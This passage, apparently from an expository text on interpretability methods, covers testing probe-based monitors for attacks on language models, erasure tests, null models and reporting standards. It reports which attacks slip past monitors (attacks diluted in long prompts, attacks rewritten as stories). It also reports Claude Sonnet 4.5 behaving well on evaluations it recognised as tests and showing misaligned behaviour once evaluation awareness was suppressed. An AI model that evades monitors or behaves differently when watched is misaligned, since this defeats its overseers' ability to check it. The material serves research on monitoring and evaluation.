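They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. For ordinary traffic, they used requests unrelated to coding in validation and coding requests in testing, to avoid tuning the threshold to the test data.

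The table compares four monitors. One linear probe averages its score over all tokens. Another keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, and reports the highest value that average reaches. The selected probe passes each hidden state through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and reports the highest of these averages. The last monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt.

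| Input | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
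| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the rest of the prompt diluted the signal. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Reporting the highest running average fixed this, but a long harmless prompt gives the probe many more chances to cross the threshold by accident. The windowed probe largely avoided both problems without training on long prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

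Even the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Averaging the results over all these inputs would hide this failure and the linear probe's failure on long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025, so for this monitor, the choice of how to combine tokens mattered much more than the choice of starting point.

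They also passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending it about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. A second monitor can also ease the base-rate problem. In the example with 1,089 alarms, suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real. The gain would be smaller if both monitors tended to make the same mistakes.

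### When averaging several refitted probes helps

A developer who has already refitted a probe many times can average the scores of the refits. If each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two refits have a correlation of ρ, the average of B refits has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Averaging ten refits reduces the variance to 28% of its original value when the correlation is 0.2, but only to 91% when the correlation is 0.9.

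Averaging the directions from several refits helps when the refits differ for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as random starting weights, the order of the training data, or a few texts near the boundary. It doesn't help a mean-difference direction, because the average of many bootstrap mean differences is the mean difference from the full data. It also can't correct errors that every refit shares, such as those caused by a confound in the labels or a lack of long prompts in the training set.

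Before averaging, the developer should rescale each probe's scores to have the same mean and standard deviation on a common set of harmless texts, so that no probe dominates the average. The average also needs its own threshold. For linear probes at the same layer, averaging takes no more computation in deployment than using a single probe, because the average score is the score along the average of the rescaled weight vectors.

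### The full monitoring test

1. Choose the false-positive rate from the expected traffic and the number of alarms that reviewers can handle. With a million requests a day and time to review 500 alarms, it can be at most about 0.05%.
2. Collect texts from several sources, and reserve whole sources for testing. Include long inputs, harmless texts that sound harmful, attempts to evade the monitor, and the confounds and prompt wordings discussed in the section on what to resample.
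3. Set the threshold on harmless texts that resemble real traffic but are separate from the test set. Freeze it, then report the recall and false-positive rate for each test source, with intervals that resample whole conversations or runs.
4. Refit the probe on at least 20 random halves of the training groups. Set each refit's threshold to the same false-positive rate on the same harmless texts, then score the same test texts with every refit.
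5. Report how much the recall, the false-positive rate and the score of each text vary across refits. Also report the overlap between the sets of flagged texts, separately for real and false alarms.
6. Leave out one training source at a time, refit, and test on the omitted source.
7. Train a text-only classifier on the same data and test it on the same sources. If the budget allows, also compare the probe with a language model that reads the text and with the monitored model's own answer to a follow-up question.
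8. After every model update, run the old probe on stored harmless and labelled texts. Reset the threshold, then measure the recall again. If it has fallen, retrain the probe.

Refits with the same false-positive rate can flag different texts, as in the earlier comparison of two monitors, so measuring the overlap between their flagged texts can reveal instability that doesn't show up in the overall rates. Each refit uses only half the data, so the final probe's alarms should be somewhat more stable than the refits' alarms. Texts that only some refits flag are good candidates for a second-stage monitor.

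## The evidence each kind of claim needs

After testing a direction for monitoring and steering, a developer still has to say what the direction is. Good scores on held-out texts can support the claim that a probe at layer 16 picks out false statements, but they can't establish that layer 16 is where the model represents truth, because that is a claim about how the model works. The table orders the common claims by how much they imply about the model.

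| Claim | Test that supports it | Result that defeats it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction is reproducible | Directions from separate halves of the data agree, with different sources or templates in each half | Agreement is no higher than with shuffled labels | That it tracks the concept |
| It detects the concept | It works at a fixed threshold on new sources, including texts that separate the concept from its likely correlates | The score on those texts is near or below chance | That the model makes any use of it |
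| It changes behaviour | Adding it shifts answers to new prompts as intended, by more than control vectors with the same side effect | Control vectors do as much, or the shift goes the wrong way | That the model relies on it when nobody steers |
| The model uses it | Erasing every linear trace of the concept harms the behaviour more than erasing random subspaces of the same size | The behaviour survives the erasure | That the erased part held only this concept |
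| It is the model's representation of the concept | It passes every test above, and further experiments rule out rival directions | A different direction passes the same tests | That no untested rival exists |

A direction can pass a test low in the table but fail one above it. For example, Gemma's mean-difference direction steered truthfulness but barely detected it.

### When the wording goes further than the test

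Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using three kinds of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. A study of refusal might ask:

- whether hidden states predict which requests the model refuses (association)
- whether changing a hidden state changes how often the model refuses (intervention)
- whether a particular change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it in fact answered (counterfactual)

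A probe can show only that a vector is associated with refusal. Steering can show how intervening with that vector changes the model's behavior, but only for the prompts and strengths tested. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's own refusal mechanism, or that the vector would work against new ways of getting around refusals.

Joshi and colleagues also used language models, with some human checking, to compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 53% of the claims could suggest stronger evidence than the method provides, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The models agreed only moderately on how strong a claim a given wording makes. The paper itself classifies "encodes" in two ways, as a counterfactual claim in the audit's codebook and as an association in the checklist. A developer can avoid this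 ambiguity by writing that a probe can decode the concept.

### Does the model use the direction?

Researchers often test whether a model uses a concept by deleting the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, they replace each hidden state h with h − (w·h)w and see whether the model gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the concept can remain fully readable after this deletion.

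Suppose the hidden state holds a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The model's performance may drop sharply or stay the same, depending on which entry its later layers read. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the second entry still holds it.

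Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the deletion of one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. A proper test has to keep deleting:

1. Fit a probe and delete its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and delete that direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Delete all of these directions in the running model, and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same dimension.

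Deleting a single direction instead of the whole subspace can reverse the conclusion of an erasure test. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained model to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang deleted one direction and nearly all of it when he deleted the whole subspace. In relative terms, erasing the subspace reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while erasing random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%.

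A nonlinear trace of the concept may survive the deletion, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. If behaviour does change, the deleted subspace may also have carried other information the task needs, and losing that could explain the change. Jiang's tasks have exact internal states to track, and it is less clear how well the method would work for a concept as loosely defined as honesty.

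A probe can also detect a concept that the model doesn't use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of a model feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output, for concepts including toxicity and truthfulness. Disabling the components that fed only the probe made the probe's score collapse but left the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Disabling those that fed only the output changed the generated text every time and hardly affected the probe.

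Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that authors should state what such tests assume. For probing, they list three assumptions: the concept occupies a small part of the hidden state, the deletion removes the concept completely, and any change in behaviour comes from losing the concept. Jiang's refitted probes directly test the second assumption. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on its assumptions. They report the same for a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders in that audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section.

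### Why "the representation" is harder to establish

Even if a model uses a direction, it may also use others for the same purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who sets B to zero finds that A alone reproduces the network's output, and another who sets A to zero finds the same for B. Each could claim to have found the mechanism, and preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't settle the question because both are equally simple.

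A different experiment shows that a complete account has to include both A and B, because setting either one to 1 when X is 0 changes the output. The equivalent for a concept direction is to search for other directions that carry the concept and intervene on each separately. If several of them work, the defensible claim is about the subspace they span. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular truth directions, which suggests that concepts may commonly have several such directions.

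### Finding explanations in random networks

*Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar checks. Its demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its hidden states correlated with sentiment at the 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

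Correcting for the number of comparisons deals with the weak correlations. But even after this correction, a probe on a random network can succeed because the network preserves information that was already in the text. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so the average hidden state of a review works roughly like a scrambled count of its words. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which parts of that count go with praise.

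A null model is a version of the data or network that lacks the structure a claim is about. Running the whole method on it shows what the method reports when the claim is false. To turn the comparison into a p-value, a developer runs the method on B null versions and computes

p = (1 + number of null results at least as extreme)/(1 + B)

Suppose a probe on the trained model has an AUROC of 0.71, and the developer repeats the analysis on 99 random networks. If three of them reach 0.71 or more, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If none do, p is 0.01. The added ones count the trained model's own score among the possible outcomes. If the trained model were no different from the random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would have a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. Without the added ones, p would be zero whenever no random network reached the trained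 model's score, and 99 runs can't justify that much certainty.

*Dead Salmons* applied this test, with 100 random networks each time, to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment:** Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks.
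- **Location:** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The null networks kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the later blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

These results show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that training gave BERT information about sentiment, but not that BERT lacks this information. The distinction may not matter for a monitor, since a developer can use information from any source, though a classifier that reads only the text might then do the same job with less compute.

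### Matching the null to the claim

Each null removes something different, so a direction can beat one and still fail the test that matters.

| Null or control | What it removes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across texts | The link between texts and the concept | The direction is reproducible, or detects something |
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | Training made the concept easier to read |
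| Trained embeddings with random later blocks | What the later layers learned | The later layers add to what the words provide |
| Random rotation of the hidden states | The special role of individual entries | Particular neurons carry the concept |
| Control vectors at the same side effect | The vector's link to the concept | The direction changes behaviour |
| Random subspaces of the same dimension | The link between the erased part and the concept | The model uses the concept |

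Applying the same rotation to every hidden state preserves all distances and angles between texts, so a mean difference or an ordinary ridge probe fitted to the rotated states classifies exactly as well as before. Rotated hidden states therefore can't serve as a null for detection by a dense direction. They are useful for testing a sparse probe, which depends on the choice of axes: if ten rotated coordinates work as well as ten neurons, the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on using individual neurons.

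For probes that label single words, researchers also use control tasks, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Each task gives every word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed on such a task only by memorising words, so if it scores highly, its score on the real task may also reflect memorisation.

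None of the null comparisons in the table can establish that a direction is the model's representation of truthfulness. The serious competing explanations, such as obedience to instructions, involve real features that also easily outperform random alternatives.

### How circuit findings change with the data and settings

A p-value accounts for chance under one fixed analysis, but another researcher might reasonably have analysed the same model differently. Most of the direct evidence on how such choices affect results concerns circuits. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection in a network by how much the output changes when they replace that connection's signal with the one from an altered prompt. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the strongest connections.

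*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* repeated this process for three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits from 100 bootstrap resamples had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for circuits from new datasets drawn from the same source and 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts. The lower similarity across resamples is surprising because resamples share data, so their circuits should agree more than those from new datasets. Repeated prompts within each resample may partly explain it. The paraphrasing average is also not fully comparable with the other two because it leaves out one of the three tasks.

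Changing the settings had larger effects. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. In the chat version of Llama, changing how the method combined scores and replaced signals turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10, with only three connections in common. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so how closely they matched its behaviour couldn't show which was right.

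The paper recommends that researchers:

- report how a circuit's structure and performance vary over at least 100 bootstrap resamples
- justify their settings and show what happens when these change
- vary the strength of the intervention instead of relying on one

One paper tentatively suggests a minimum average Jaccard similarity of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. That threshold shouldn't be applied to bootstrap cosines between concept directions, which have a high noise floor.

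*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much the choice of analysis settings changes the written conclusion. Mahale analysed one task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, and converted each resulting circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. A circuit was found under 7,561 of the combinations, and two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

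Holding the choice of prompts fixed reduced the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced it by 14 points. Resampling only the prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed about the location when size was held constant and left out of the statement.

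The study also shows how a badly matched null can mislead. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 42% of random pairs. Overall, though, random circuits seemed more consistent than discovered ones, with 68% of pairs disagreeing, because large random circuits touch every component and so always lead to the same statement.

Concept directions may be less fragile, since a mean difference has no cutoff that a small change in score could cross. But a developer still chooses the layer, token, estimator and prompt. Refitting the direction under several defensible combinations of these choices, and reporting the full range of results, would show whether the conclusion depends on the choices.

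### Many tests and movable thresholds

Suppose a developer tests five concepts at 32 layers with three penalties. That makes 480 tests. If no direction carried any signal, about 24 tests would still have p-values of 0.05 or less, and a report that mentioned only the best result would look convincing.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value of about 0.0001, which takes at least 9,599 null runs per test. It is also stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers give similar results.

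A less demanding method includes the search for the best layer and penalty in the analysis. The developer shuffles a concept's labels 99 times, repeats the whole search after each shuffle, and records the best score. Suppose the best AUROC with the real labels is 0.68, at layer 18. If only one shuffle reaches 0.68 at that layer, the p-value there is 2/100, or 0.02. But if 11 shuffles reach 0.68 anywhere in the search, the correct p-value is 12/100, or 0.12.

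A developer who screens many concepts has one p-value per concept and can limit the expected share of false discoveries with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the concepts with the k smallest p-values. With 20 concepts and 99 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so no concept can pass unless at least four reach that value. More null runs would remove this restriction. For a single concept, choosing the layer on validation data and testing it once on new data avoids the need to correct for multiple tests.

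No correction accounts for a threshold that a developer changes after seeing the results. If the developer planned to require 80% recall, measured 74%, and then decided that 70% was adequate, the threshold no longer tests anything. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical threshold beforehand prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the researchers recorded their plan before computing any held-out result for a model. The plan specified the data split, the layers, the recipe for the direction, and six predictions with a pass mark for each. They tested each prediction once on the held-out data, and the paper reports the misses. Mahale went further and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

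Exploratory analyses are still useful if readers can tell that they are exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or added later with a rule written before its result was known. One preregistered test showed a gain of 6.4 points, below the threshold of 8.25, and the paper lists the outcome as unclear.

A threshold should be based on a null model or on the consequences of errors in use, because fixing it early doesn't ensure that it's a good one.

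### A reporting checklist

1. State the claim in one sentence, with a verb that matches the test, such as "a probe can decode" or "adding the vector changes".
2. Give the model, layer, token, estimator, penalty and source of the texts.
3. Report the score with its interval, and say what the interval resamples.
4. Name the null or control, the number of null runs and the p-value, and give the size of the difference as well.
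5. List every layer, concept, penalty and prompt tried, and explain how the final ones were chosen.
6. Say which thresholds were fixed in advance, and mark exploratory results.
7. Name the most plausible alternative explanation and what would rule it out.
8. State which models, prompts and uses the claim covers.

### Is it enough that the direction works?

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence a useful direction needs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the real goal, such as catching deception in future models. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical measures, and concluded that it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks.

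The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so they could not have split the data in half to measure its reproducibility. It was still useful, and sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better.

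Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can predict when a method will stop working.

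The two sides ask for much of the same evidence. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and it recommends simple baselines, tests on different data, and predictions that could turn out false. Joshi and colleagues cite the work by Kramár and colleagues on Gemini's monitors as a good example of careful wording, because it describes how well the probes perform and makes no claim about how Gemini thinks. *Dead Salmons* takes a middle position, sharing the view that explanations are tools for particular purposes but pointing out that a benchmark without a null model can still reward a meaningless result.

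The pragmatic and stricter sides disagree about what to do once a direction has passed its practical tests. The pragmatic side considers using the direction justified at that point, and thinks further work on whether it is the model's true representation is worthwhile only if it helps with some other task. The stricter side still considers the claim incomplete if a different direction could have passed too.

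In the Sonnet example, according to the same statement, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring out the misbehaviour that others did. One vector that brings out misbehaviour may be enough to show that the model can misbehave, provided that control vectors don't produce the same behaviour. But any estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use depends on the vector chosen, and a vector that suppresses talk of tests doesn't necessarily give the right estimate.

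The stricter standard is also hard to meet. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain, and that the assumptions behind their identification results may not hold in deployment. In practice, the most effective remedy for misleading truth probes has been a compromise between the stricter and looser standards. Jayabahu and von Klinski and colleagues both asked which rival explanation fitted their data, as the stricter view recommends, and then built examples on which that explanation would fail. Those examples also make a better proxy task.
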